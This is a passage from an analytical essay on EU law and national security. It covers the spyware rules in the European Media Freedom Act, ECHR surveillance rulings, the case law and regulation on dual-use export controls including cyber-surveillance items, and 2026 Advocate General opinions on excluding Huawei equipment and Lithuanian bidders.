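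The European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission following the investigation* (2023), adopted that June by 411 votes to 97, accepted national security as a legitimate purpose for spyware, but only within a closed list of purposes and with proportionate use. Under it, an independent body should be able to audit every purchase, Poland and Hungary should require a judge's authorisation, and Spain should investigate 47 cases in which nobody knew who had authorised the spying. The press release, the European Parliament's *Spyware*, adds proposals to require authorities to notify the people they had targeted and to adopt a common EU legal definition of national security as a ground for surveillance. Parliament also wanted intelligence services to follow Convention 108+, a data protection treaty that can cover state security, according to the Council of Europe's *The European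 Parliament recommends EU Member States to apply Convention 108+*.

The recommendations were not binding. Five months later the Commission had still not formally replied, and the European Parliament criticised it for that in its *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission* (2023). *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the EU still had no law specifically on spyware misuse in October 2026, and that attackers have targeted at least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the European Parliament.

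One of them, Stelios Kouloglou, sat on the Pegasus committee. Popa (2026), in *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry*, reports that someone infected his phone with Pegasus in October 2022 and again in March 2023, according to the research group Citizen Lab. Nobody has identified the attacker, and Citizen Lab has no indication that the Greek government was responsible. In its 2023 resolution, Parliament noted media reports that the spyware attacks on its president came from outside the EU. Such attacks are a strong reason for the EU to secure its own phones, but a weaker reason to regulate member states' agencies, since an EU law would not restrain a foreign service. The cases in Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain are more relevant to regulating those agencies.

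### The spyware clause in the European Media Freedom Act

The one spyware rule that the EU did adopt protects journalists. The Commission's 2022 proposal for a European Media Freedom Act banned spyware on devices used by media companies, their staff and their families. But it made an exception, quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record, for spyware justified "on a case-by-case basis, on grounds of national security". Officials told Euronews (2022) that the exception was inevitable and as narrow as the law allowed. The EDPS (2022), which supervises data protection in the EU institutions, thought the safeguards insufficient and wanted exceptions defined very precisely.

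Several governments wanted more freedom than the proposal gave them. *Hardline EU governments in late push to legitimise surveillance of journalists* (Maltepioti, 2023) reports that France asked in October 2022 for an explicit exclusion from the entire Act where national security was affected. *Provisions from latest EMFA proposal are cause for concerns* (European Audiovisual Observatory) reports that in June 2023 France introduced a clause making the protection of sources "without prejudice to the Member States' responsibility for safeguarding national security". The Council adopted a similar clause that month. The Commission's exception would have required a justification in each case, whereas the Council's clause could have let a state argue that the article did not apply at all.

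Sweden, which chaired the negotiations, said the clause only repeated the treaty, and Germany's media minister also called it a clarification. Commission sources gave Maltepioti a more practical explanation, that after France's defeat over data retention the clause might let national courts decide such disputes without referring them to the Court. By November seven governments still wanted the clause, and Italy called keeping it a red line. Parliament's negotiators were equally firm that it had to be removed, but they could accept a precise list of crimes for which states might spy on journalists. Germany then suggested replacing "national security" with "the areas for which they are solely responsible".

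The final text is in the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024). Article 4 bans states from putting spyware on the devices of media companies, their editorial staff or people whose regular contact with them might reveal a source. A state may depart from the ban only under these conditions:

- **The suspect.** The state must be investigating one of the protected people, and not merely using that person's phone to find someone else.
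- **The crime.** It must be on the list used for the European arrest warrant, with a maximum sentence of at least three years, or be another serious crime with a maximum of at least five.
- **Approval.** A judge or another independent authority must authorise the spyware in advance, except in urgent cases, and review it regularly.
- **Necessity.** The spyware must be proportionate, and no less intrusive measure may be adequate.

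National security is no longer a separate ground for using spyware. Instead, Article 4(9) provides that member states' responsibilities "as laid down in the TEU and the TFEU are respected". The preamble mentions Article 4(2) TEU, but Article 4(9) does not contain the words "national security".

This wording can be read two ways. An intelligence service could argue that the ban does not apply because it is carrying out a task reserved to its government. A journalist could argue that Article 4(9) adds nothing to the treaty, and that the Court has never accepted a security purpose as enough to avoid an EU law. The journalist's reading seems better, because the negotiators replaced the national security exception with a list of crimes, and that list would mean little if a government could avoid it by using a different agency. But the Court has so far dealt mainly with duties on companies, and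 here it would have to judge the state's own spying.

Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist, found that someone had put the Predator spyware on his phone in 2021 while he was investigating corruption at a bank. He later learned that the Greek secret service was also monitoring him, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. To put spyware on his phone now, a state agency would need to suspect him, or someone close to his work, of a sufficiently serious crime. Looking for his sources would not be enough. But if national law punishes publishing state secrets with five years in prison, quoting a classified document might be a serious enough crime.

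In *Article 4 of the European media freedom act*, Kermer (2024) objects that the article essentially legalises the use of spyware. Article 4 does allow states to hack journalists sometimes, but they were already doing so, and the Act adds conditions that a court can enforce. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, which reports that the risk from state surveillance has risen by over 20% since 2020, calls the article "crucial, timely and unprecedented".

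One safeguard became weaker during the negotiations. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* explains that, under the proposal, an independent authority would have given journalists an opinion on their complaint within three months. The final Act requires only an authority that helps them exercise their right to go to court.

### The human rights convention and national oversight

People who are not journalists rely mainly on their national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. The human rights court in Strasbourg applies it to intelligence services as well as police, whether a company or the state collected the data.

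In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered British intelligence's bulk interception of communications. It accepted that a state may intercept in bulk to protect national security, but required safeguards throughout, including independent approval at the outset and independent review afterwards. The British system violated Article 8 because a minister approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms, and searches linked to particular people needed no prior internal authorisation. It also violated freedom of expression because it did not adequately protect journalists' confidential material.

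*Pietrzak v Poland* is closer to the spyware cases because it also concerned surveillance of chosen individuals. A lawyer and four people who worked for or advised campaign groups suspected that the Polish services were watching them, but could not prove it. As the European Court of Human Rights' *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024) explains, the judges did not require proof, because Polish law allowed surveillance of almost anyone who used a phone or the internet and offered no effective way to challenge it. They found three violations:

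- **Targeted surveillance.** Judges had to authorise it, but the law did not require them to check for a reasonable suspicion. The authorities never had to tell the target, even when it could no longer do any harm.
- **Data retention.** Companies kept everyone's records for 12 months, and the services could consult them at any time.
- **Counter-terrorism.** The head of the internal security agency could order surveillance of foreigners for three months without independent review.

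Notification is especially important with spyware, because its traces are hard to find and victims who never learn of the attack cannot file a complaint. The European Court of Human Rights wanted the authorities to notify people once doing so would no longer endanger the operation.

The Convention covers more kinds of surveillance than EU law, but its remedies are weaker. If a national surveillance law conflicts with EU law, a national court has to set it aside, and the Commission can sue the state and eventually seek fines. The Strasbourg court can declare a violation and award money, but it cannot annul the law. The state then has to change its own rules while a committee of governments supervises. The first Polish applicants went to Strasbourg in September 2017 and won in May 2024. They had not asked for damages, and Poland had to pay about €3,150 in costs. EU remedies have limits too,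 as France's yearly retention orders show, but France at least had to rebuild its rules around the EU court's conditions.

National oversight bodies can act sooner than either court and can inspect files that the target will never see. But they help only if they are independent of the government and willing to refuse requests. EDRi's *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens’ privacy rights* reports that Polish courts approve as many as 99% of wiretap requests, and attributes this to a procedure that encourages judges to agree. A high approval rate could also mean that the police bring only good cases, but Polish judges did not have to check the suspicion behind the requests. Parliament's inquiry found that the Polish and Hungarian governments had dismantled independent oversight, and Parliament told Greece to respect the independence of its communications privacy authority.

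### The case for keeping intelligence methods out of common rules

Governments have practical reasons for resisting EU rules on their intelligence methods. Spyware stops working once the phone maker learns which flaw it exploits, so a court case or a notice to the target could make an expensive tool useless. Allies may stop sharing information with a service that cannot keep it secret. Member states also face different threats, and if an attack succeeds, voters will blame their national government, not the EU.

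These are good reasons to keep tools and targets secret, but weaker reasons to reject common rules on who must approve and review an operation. A judge can approve the use of spyware without publishing how it works, and the Convention already subjects the same services to independent safeguards. Notifying the people targeted is harder to reconcile with secrecy, but a state can wait until doing so would no longer cause harm.

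The argument about voters assumes that they can find out what their government has done. In its recommendations, Parliament condemned governments for using spyware to monitor and discredit opposition members and critics, who would normally hold those governments to account.

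## Who decides on exports of dual-use technology?

National governments decide whether a firm may export a dual-use item, but they must follow an EU regulation. In the 1990s, the Court ruled that export restrictions belong to trade policy, where only the EU has power, even if a state imposes them for security reasons. But it also accepted that EU trade law lets states refuse exports on public security grounds, and it interpreted "public security" broadly. Governments therefore kept most of the decisions without needing an exemption from EU law.

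### A machine for Moscow and an oven for Libya

In May 1985 customs officers at Luxembourg airport seized an American machine on its way to Moscow. A French company had sold it to a Soviet purchasing agency as part of a unit for making bubble memory circuits, a type of computer memory. The company's managing director, Aimé Richardt, had completed the export formalities in France, but Aeroflot cancelled the flight from Paris and Air France sent the goods to Luxembourg by lorry. Luxembourg required a special licence for strategic goods in transit to the Soviet Union, and its officials believed the declarations were meant to hide what the machine was. A criminal court dismissed the charges against Richardt but confiscated the machine.

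In *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991) (C-367/89), a case referred by Luxembourg's highest court, the European Court of Justice held that an EU transit document did not remove the need for a national licence. The EU's transit rules covered all goods, including strategic ones, so EU law applied to the machine in this case. But Article 36 of the treaty allows restrictions on transit for public security, which includes a state's external security. Luxembourg could therefore demand its own licence even though the French formalities were complete.

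The Court added that Article 36 lets states depart from free movement only as far as necessary and does not reserve any subject to them. Confiscation might go too far if sending the machine back to France would have been enough. The national court in Luxembourg had to decide whether it did, taking into account the nature of the goods and whether Richardt had acted in good faith.

Richardt's machine was only passing through Luxembourg. When a firm instead exports from its own country to one outside the EU, the common trade policy applies, and member states may restrict the export only if the EU has authorised them to.

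The German firm Fritz Werner had installed a repair shop with a foundry in Libya around 1980. In 1991 it applied for a licence to send a vacuum induction oven there. Germany feared that Libya would use such ovens in its missile programme, so that year it added them to its control list for exports to Libya and refused the licence. An administrative court in Frankfurt thought that the government's reasons had more to do with Germany's reputation than with public security. It asked whether EU trade policy covers only measures with commercial aims, or also those that serve foreign policy and security.

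In *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995) (C-70/94), the Court held that the EU's common commercial policy covers measures that prevent or restrict exports, even when their aim is foreign policy or security. Otherwise, each state could limit the EU's power over trade by deciding, in the light of its own foreign policy, what counted as trade.

Germany therefore needed the EU's authorisation. The Court found this authorisation in a 1969 regulation that made exports free but let states restrict them on grounds such as public security. It gave "public security" the same wide meaning as in *Richardt*, because a narrower meaning would have left states freer to restrict trade inside the EU than trade with the rest of the world. It also accepted that foreign policy and security are hard to separate, so a serious disturbance to a country's foreign relations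 may threaten its security. On that reading, Germany could require a licence for the oven, although the Frankfurt court still had to apply the ruling to the facts.

On the same day, the Court decided *Leifer* (1995) (C-83/94), in which three men faced criminal charges in Darmstadt for supplying plant and chemicals to Iraq without export licences. The Court held that national authorities have some discretion in judging what public security requires. Depending on the circumstances, such as the political situation in the destination country, a state may require the exporter to prove that the goods are for civilian use, or even refuse a licence because they are objectively suitable for military use. This nearly reverses the burden of proof in the procurement cases, where the government has to prove that its purchase qualifies for the exemption.

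A British dispute from the Yugoslav wars shows the limit of this discretion. The Italian company Centro-Com had sold medical goods to Montenegro, which was under United Nations sanctions. Italy had authorised the exports, and the buyer's money was in a London bank. The British Treasury suspected abuse of the exception for medical supplies, so it stopped releasing Serbian and Montenegrin funds for goods not exported from Britain.

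In *R v HM Treasury and another, ex parte Centro-Com Srl* (C-124/95), Britain argued that Italy's authorisation did not oblige other states to permit payment, and that sanctions were not a matter of trade policy. The Court rejected both arguments in 1997. It held that states keep their foreign policy powers but must use them consistently with EU law, and that blocking payment for an export restricts the export. Britain could not rely on public security either, because the EU's sanctions regulation already provided for checks by the exporting state, which other member states have to trust.

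Luxembourg had been free to check goods exported from France, but the EU then had no common rules on strategic exports. By the time of *Centro-Com*, an EU regulation covered the trade in question. States seem to have the most discretion over what leaves their own territory, and the least when they second-guess how another state applies common rules.

### From two legal texts to one

When governments negotiated the first common controls on dual-use goods, they split them between a trade regulation and a separate intergovernmental decision because they did not accept that the EU's trade powers covered the whole subject. According to the preamble in EU Monitor's *Regulation 1994/3381* (1994), decisions on which goods and destinations to list were "of a strategic nature" and so fell to the member states. A British minister told Parliament that all 12 governments had agreed both texts and called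 the agreement a first step towards a common system, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1994 vol 247 c535W* (1994). The regulation, available on EUR-Lex, also preserved each state's right to control dual-use goods for public security until there was more harmonisation.

*Werner* undermined this division a year later. If a ban on exporting ovens remains part of trade policy even when its aim is security, it is hard to see why the list of ovens should not. The Council of the European Union (2000) moved the lists into a new regulation, which required national export decisions to stay within the common trade policy but left national authorities responsible for deciding on licence applications. The EU replaced this regulation in 2009 and again with Regulation 2021/821, which has applied since September 2021 and keeps the same arrangement.

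### How the 2021 regulation works

A firm that wants to send a product outside the EU goes through these steps:

1. It checks the EU control list, which has more than 1,800 items in ten categories. The Commission updates the list, mainly to follow four international groups of supplier countries. The best known is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology.
2. If the product is on the list, the firm needs a licence from the authority of the country where it is established. The licence is valid throughout the EU. Most listed items can move between member states without one.
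3. The authority considers the buyer, the likely use and the risks to security and human rights. If another member state has recently refused an essentially identical export, the authority has to consult it, but may still grant the licence if it explains why.
4. If the product is not on the list, the firm may still need a licence because of its intended use. These rules are known as catch-all controls.
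5. The firm also has to check whether its own country controls the product under a national list.

The firm may not need an individual decision for routine trade. A global licence can cover many products and destinations, and a general authorisation lets any firm that meets its conditions export certain items. The most important general authorisation, EU001, covers ten destinations, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom.

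The oldest catch-all controls, now in Article 4, apply to unlisted items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, to military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or to illegally exported military goods. A firm needs a licence if the authority tells it that the item may be for one of these uses. A firm that already knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

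States may go further and require a licence when a firm only has grounds for suspicion. Fifteen states and part of Belgium have done so, according to the European Commission's information note on national measures, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. The same suspicion about a customer therefore creates a licence requirement in Italy or Sweden but not in Germany.

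The buyer can matter more than the product. The law firm CMS describes an Austrian dispute over training aircraft for Myanmar, which is under an arms embargo because of its systematic human rights violations. The aircraft have no military components, but military pilots were also to train on them. Austria's authority first approved the sale, then prohibited the remaining deliveries after the manufacturer had delivered some of the aircraft and a flight simulator. The manufacturer appealed to the Federal Administrative Court.

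### National lists and their effect abroad

Under Article 9 of the regulation, a state may control or ban exports of unlisted items to protect human rights or public security, including to prevent terrorism. The European Commission's note of May 2026 records such controls in 19 states, all except Belgium, Greece, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia. But about half of the 19 have only passed a law that lets a minister, government or committee act if necessary. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden have named particular goods, either in the note or in national orders and annexes.

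These lists have a limited effect in other member states under Article 10. For example, Germany's list includes certain laser terminals for communicating with spacecraft, while Poland has no list. If a Polish firm wants to export such a terminal outside the EU, it needs a licence only if the Polish authority tells it that the terminal may be for a use that endangers public security or human rights. Otherwise, the firm can export the terminal without a licence, although a German competitor would need one.

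A German firm might then try to sell the terminal to a Polish subsidiary and export it from there. Article 11 lets states require a licence for a transfer within the EU if the final destination is outside the EU. Germany, twelve other states and part of Belgium have this rule. France, Spain and Italy have national lists but not this rule.

According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), national experts were discussing in 2022 how a "national control list" differs from other "national measures" under Article 9. The difference matters because other states can apply Article 10 only on the basis of a list.

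Military goods fall outside this system. Governments license them under national law, and Article 346 TFEU protects their right to control the arms trade. They have agreed on common criteria for these decisions in Common Position 2008/944, a foreign policy instrument that the Court has almost no power to review. Under the criteria, governments must consider, for instance, whether the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression. Dual-use authorities must take the same criteria into account, so an official may ask similar questions about an armoured vehicle and an interception system. But a firm that is refused a licence for the interception system can argue that the refusal breaches an EU regulation, which the Court can interpret.

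### Chips and quantum computers

The international groups behind the EU list work by consensus, and Russia belongs to one of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Wassenaar members struggled to agree on new controls, while governments were growing more worried about advanced chips and quantum computers. Several EU states used national lists instead.

The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, requires licences for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment. France adopted an order on quantum computers and advanced electronics in February 2024. Germany's list includes etching machines, software for reconstructing a chip's design from microscope images, and technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer type. It also covers quantum computers with 34 or more qubits, the basic units of quantum information. Computers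 with fewer qubits are controlled only at lower error rates, while those with 2,000 or more are controlled regardless of error rate.

Other governments have used the same article for different purposes. Lithuania bans the export of many goods, including ball bearings, electric motors, telephones and lorries, through its road crossings with non-EU countries. Italy controls exports of small aircraft engines, including those for drones, to Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. These 2023 measures look like attempts to stop goods from reaching Russia through its neighbours and partners. Latvia's list covers powerful air guns and software that intelligence services use to secretly extract, destroy or change information.

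The Commission worried about this patchwork. In a January 2024 white paper, it proposed adding items to the EU list when delays in the international groups held them up. It also proposed a senior political forum on export controls, better coordination of new national lists and an early evaluation of the regulation. In a later recommendation, it asked states to share information about their lists, but only voluntarily.

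In the autumn of 2025, Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 added controls on quantum computers, chip-making equipment and advanced computing chips to the EU list. The Wassenaar Arrangement had not formally adopted some of these controls. According to the European Commission's note, the regulation superseded all but a few entries on Finland's national list. In this case, national lists were a first stage towards a common one.

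These controls affect AI mostly through hardware, because developers need advanced chips to train large models. None of the national entries the note describes in detail mentions an AI model. Software that uses AI can also fall under the rules on surveillance exports, which governments argued about for almost five years.

### The dispute over surveillance exports, 2016 to 2021

The EU began controlling exports of interception systems in 2012, after the Libyan regime had used such tools. It later added other categories, including software for breaking into devices. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the EU list still covers only tools made specifically for police and intelligence services. Governments have been reluctant to add technologies that also have ordinary uses, for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate security products.

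In a draft leaked in July 2016, the European Commission (2016) listed human rights protection among the aims of its planned reform, alongside peace, security and free trade. Its formal proposal that September contained two new controls, an EU list of surveillance technology that went beyond the international lists and a catch-all control for any unlisted item that might be used for serious human rights violations.

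The European Parliament supported both the catch-all control and the EU surveillance list in January 2018, but governments were divided. Some feared that an EU-only list would handicap European firms while competitors elsewhere kept selling, and thought exporters could not be expected to judge human rights risks. The Council's first negotiating position, in 2019, included neither measure. In July 2020 its presidency circulated a revised compromise on unlisted items (Council of the European Union, *Recast of Regulation 428/2009*, 2020). The deal Parliament and the Council reached that November kept the catch-all control only for cyber-surveillance items and did not create an EU surveillance list.

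The result is Article 5 of the 2021 regulation, which covers unlisted items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, gathering or analysing data from computer and telecoms systems. A firm needs a licence to export such an item if the authority tells it that the item may be intended for use in internal repression or in serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If a firm learns of such an intended use from its own checks, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Article 5 concerns only exports, so it does not restrict the use of spyware by governments inside the EU.

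States can again extend the duty to cases of suspicion. Nine states and part of Belgium have done so for surveillance items. Germany and France have not, although Germany and Spain control some surveillance equipment, such as systems for storing call data, through their national lists. Exporters across the EU can also be warned about a particular item, but only if every member state agrees that exports of that kind need a licence.

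### What the 2024 guidelines added

The regulation provided for guidelines for exporters, which the EU published in October 2024. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), an item is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. Ordinary products for billing, marketing or network security do not count. Like the design test for military equipment in procurement, this test depends more on the product's design than on the buyer's intended use.

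Surveillance is covert if the people being watched could not objectively expect it. A firm is "aware" of a misuse only if it has positive knowledge of it; knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. But the firm cannot avoid that knowledge by asking no questions, because it has to examine the product, the buyer and the destination country. Warning signs include marketing that mentions covert surveillance and a buyer with obvious ties to a repressive government.

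Software that follows a person from camera to camera is still difficult to classify. Under the guidelines, cameras that film people in public are not cyber-surveillance items by themselves, but a system that combines cameras with AI could be one, and so could face recognition software that analyses stored video. Either counts only if its developer designed it mainly for covert surveillance, and SIPRI doubts that this is true of software that uses footage from publicly visible cameras. However, under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can be covert if the operator uses the data for a purpose that people do not know about. An exporter could therefore reasonably argue either that the software is a cyber-surveillance item or that it is not.

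SIPRI found in October 2024 that states and exporters had made only limited use of Article 5. It thought one likely reason was that firms did not know how to apply the article. Businesses had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the published guidelines contain no case studies. The guidelines take the meaning of repression and serious violations from the criteria for arms exports, which do not cover a buyer's past use of surveillance tools.

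The 2024 figures are consistent with limited use of the new catch-all control. According to the European Commission, states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, including 233 for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. The EU list already covers all three types, so the catch-all control can account for at most the remaining 23 applications. States granted 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 330 and 20 the year before. These figures exclude sales that firms dropped before applying and unlisted products that firms exported without asking.

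### Licences and refusals

Surveillance technology is a small part of dual-use trade. The European Commission puts the value of all authorised dual-use trade in 2024 at €77.6 billion, or 3% of the EU's goods exports, up from €71 billion in 2023. Among individual licences, nuclear materials and equipment were the largest category by value, and China was the largest destination, at €9.6 billion, more than three times as much as the United States. National controls on chip technology have not stopped Europe's wider dual-use exports to China.

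States refused 487 applications, worth €0.2 billion. The Commission describes this as 0.01% of EU exports, but that total includes ordinary goods such as cars and cheese. Refusals equal about 0.3% of the value of authorised dual-use trade. This low share doesn't prove that officials approve almost anything, because firms have little reason to spend months on an application they expect to lose, and a good authority may warn them off early.

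According to the same report, global licences account for 47% of the authorised value, but each state designs them differently, so the Commission cannot say precisely what was sold to whom under them. The equivalent of 415 full-time staff administer the controls across the EU. States reported 270 infringements in 2024, up from 192, and imposed 144 penalties. The increase could reflect more illegal exports or better detection.

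### Why governments accepted common rules

Governments would probably not have agreed to a common regime that took licensing decisions away from them. In 1994 they kept even the lists of controlled goods out of the trade regulation. They accepted the lists as EU law in 2000, in a regulation that left licensing to them. When the Commission proposed in 2016 to add a broad human rights control and an EU list of surveillance technology, the Council resisted until little of either remained. Export controls also depend on intelligence about buyers, which governments are reluctant to share with 26 other member states.

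This flexibility has brought benefits. Governments have mostly used the powers that the export control regulation gives them and notified the Commission, whereas those that lost data retention cases in the Court looked for ways to keep their old laws. The Commission publishes the national export control measures in one document, so a firm in Portugal can look up what Germany controls. A national list can also lead to an EU one, as Finland's case shows.

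The argument for national discretion helps explain how the regime came about, but it does not justify every gap in it. National authorities would still decide each licence under a shared duty to act on suspicion, but the EU lets each member state choose whether to impose that duty. In 2025, the governments agreed on a common list of new chip and quantum controls and kept their power to decide licences. Governments could therefore keep their discretion even if their national lists differed less than they do now.

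The differences also put pressure on the more cautious states. If one country refuses to let a firm sell an interception system, another can allow a rival firm to sell a similar one after consulting the first. The first country's firm then loses the contract, and the people that country hoped to protect are under surveillance anyway. An EU-wide warning under Article 5 would discourage this, but any government with its own surveillance industry can block one by withholding its agreement.

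## Can governments shut out technology suppliers on national security grounds?

Governments can probably shut out a supplier they consider a security risk, but they have to assess the particular risk and let a judge review the decision. Two Advocates General gave the Court this advice in 2026, in an Estonian case about Huawei equipment and a Lithuanian case about firms barred from public tenders. Neither case appears to have reached judgment by early December 2026.

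In the procurement cases, governments cited security to escape their own duties, but here they cite it to restrict a company. Whether EU law covers the measure is still a question, because the company has rights under that law. A phone operator may run a network anywhere in the EU, and a car dealer may compete for public contracts on equal terms. If security measures lay wholly outside EU law, a government could protect a domestic firm by calling its foreign rival a threat, and the rival could not rely on EU law to ask for evidence.

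### Estonia's refusal to authorise Huawei equipment

Elisa Eesti, a subsidiary of the Finnish company Elisa, runs one of Estonia's three national mobile networks. According to Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion, *Conclusioni dell'avvocata generale Tamara Ćapeta* (2026), the network's core, which controls all the traffic, used equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, while the radio network, the base stations that phones connect to, used Huawei's.

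Estonian operators need a permit for their network hardware and software, which must not endanger national security. The law lists 12 criteria for deciding whether a manufacturer is high-risk. Most concern the manufacturer's home country, such as whether the country behaves aggressively in cyberspace or could force the company to act against Estonia's security. Others concern the company's ownership, funding and ability to keep delivering. Only one concerns flaws in its products, although the law treats a product's technical features as a separate source of risk.

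In March 2022 Elisa Eesti asked for permission to keep its older Huawei equipment and add Huawei's 5G equipment. The government's cybersecurity council found a risk under all 12 criteria. That November the regulator issued a temporary permit for the longest periods the law allowed. It ran until the end of 2025 for 5G and the end of 2029 for 2G to 4G.

Elisa Eesti sued, arguing that the authorities had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was or what damage it could do. The authorities replied that a probable and foreseeable risk was enough, and that the decision was Estonia's alone, so the courts could review it only to a limited extent.

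The administrative court in Tallinn sent the EU's Court of Justice six questions. It asked whether the European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's main telecoms directive, covered the permit rules, and whether the rules' security purpose exempted them from it. It also asked whether the rules restricted the freedom to provide networks, and what followed if Estonia had not notified the European Commission of them. Finally, it asked whether the authorities had to examine the specific equipment, and whether the operator had lost its property.

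Ćapeta concluded that the Code applied, because it obliges states to ensure that operators manage security risks, and Estonia had passed the permit rules to carry out that obligation. Under another clause, the Code does not affect measures states take for public security and defence. She read this clause as an expression of Article 4(2) TEU, which the Court had refused, in the data retention rulings among others, to treat as a general exemption from EU law.

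She had to explain why the Estonian case differed from a 2021 judgment that excluded some military activities from the EU's directive on working time. The Court excluded them because they were so unusual that the armed forces could never comply with the directive while carrying them out. Nothing comparable prevented Estonia from complying with the Code, which itself requires secure networks, and she wrote that the EU's aims and Estonia's coincided. That makes the Estonian case fairly easy, since a government will more often want to do something for security that an EU law discourages.

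Estonia, Spain, France, Italy and the Commission argued that the permit was merely a condition of running a network, not a restriction that the state had to justify. Ćapeta disagreed because, on their view, any measure a state chose in the name of network security would escape a proportionality review, even a rule that all equipment had to come from domestic manufacturers. She also thought Estonia should have notified the Commission of the restriction, but could enforce the law even if it had not.

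### What counts as a specific assessment

Ćapeta advised that a state may restrict equipment only if the risk is real, present and sufficiently serious. A general suspicion is not enough, and the authorities must consider how the operator intends to use the equipment and what could go wrong.

Ćapeta requires the authorities to give a reasonable explanation of why they identified a risk. The explanation may concern the type of equipment, the manufacturer or the manufacturer's home country. The authorities do not have to find a hidden back door in a base station, so Courthouse News's summary of this as a demand for "real proof of a threat" is a little too strong. Ćapeta also lets the national judge take into account the EU's non-binding documents. In one of them, the Commission found that Huawei posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, partly because of its links to the Chinese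 government, and that excluding it was justified.

The risk assessment and the list of recommended safeguards, known as the 5G toolbox, are useful evidence but not entirely independent. A group of national security agencies produced them, so a government that cites them is partly citing its own officials and their colleagues.

Ćapeta's wording also leaves some doubt about how specific the assessment must be. In her reasoning, it must cover the equipment's intended use, but in the answer she proposes to the Court, it "may" do so. Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court* adopts the stricter reading, under which authorities must examine the equipment's function, location and importance in the network.

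The difference could decide a case like Elisa Eesti's, where the Huawei equipment was only in the radio network. On the stricter reading, Estonia has to explain why a Huawei base station is dangerous even though the core of the network comes from Ericsson and Nokia. It might answer that base stations can also leak data or fail on command. On the looser reading, a finding about Huawei and China may be enough, whatever the facts about Elisa Eesti's network. Ćapeta seemed to think Estonia would win, but left the decision to the Tallinn court.

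### Who pays for removing the equipment?

Elisa Eesti had bought the equipment legally, and the permit expired before the equipment wore out. The company argued that this deprived it of its property, for which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires compensation. Ćapeta considered this a limit on how the company could use its property, which in principle does not require compensation.

She made an exception for a disproportionate burden. The Tallinn court should count the time the operator had to adapt, from the day Estonia proposed the rules to the day the permit ends. Estonia says it sent the Commission a draft in October 2020. Counting from then, Elisa Eesti had about five years to replace its 5G equipment and nine to replace the rest. The court should also ask what commercial risk a prudent competitor would have accepted. An operator that bought Huawei equipment after the EU published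 its warnings in 2019 and 2020 would have a weaker claim than one that bought it in 2015.

In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the operator TDC NET about US$12 million over the removal of Huawei equipment from its network (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). Huawei had supplied the company since 2011. The court held that the removal "went beyond regulation", which suggests it considered the removal more than an ordinary limit on the use of property. If so, the court was more generous to the operator than Ćapeta would be. The two positions can coexist because national law can protect property more strongly than the Charter does.

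### Lithuania's excluded bidders

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Lithuania passed a law that lets public buyers exclude firms or bids on national security grounds. The CJEU's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026) describes two firms that lost contracts this way. Autovici was bidding to sell and hire out passenger cars when a security authority told the buyer that the firm had links to foreign actors Lithuania considered a threat. Skinest Baltija was bidding to supply railway equipment, and the buyer relied on similar information and on two 2018 government decrees that had barred the railway company from signing earlier contracts with the firm.

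Lithuania's Supreme Court asked whether EU law allows such exclusions. Advocate General Biondi's opinion of 8 September 2026 says that it does. He regards national security as a separate ground for exclusion, so the EU procurement directives' own rules on excluding bidders do not govern it. But public procurement is still a field that EU law regulates, so the state must respect proportionality and the bidder's fundamental rights. He sets these conditions:

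- **Individual assessment.** The security authority must examine the particular firm and all the relevant circumstances. Its opinion may bind the buyer.
- **Recent evidence.** The evidence must reflect the current threat and have a bearing on the contract in question.
- **Duration.** The authority must decide case by case how long an exclusion lasts.
- **Reasons.** The firm must learn at least the substance of the decision and be able to give its views, but the state may withhold classified information.
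- **Review.** The firm must be able to challenge the decision, and the judge must see everything behind it, including the secret material.

The buyer does not have to mention the security ground in the tender documents, because a careful bidder should know the general law.

If the Court agrees, the condition on recent evidence could help Skinest Baltija. The 2018 decrees were already four years old when Lithuania passed its law, and the authority would need to show that the connections behind them still exist. For Autovici, the link to the contract seems more important. A hostile owner could do damage by having the firm fit trackers to cars meant for counter-intelligence officers. The danger is harder to see if a town council is hiring cars for its building inspectors.

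### Secret evidence

The reasons for restricting Huawei are largely public, so Elisa Eesti can at least dispute them. A small firm that an intelligence service suspects because of its connections is in a worse position. If nobody tells the firm which connections raised the suspicion, it cannot show that the service has confused two people with the same name, or that a business relationship ended years ago.

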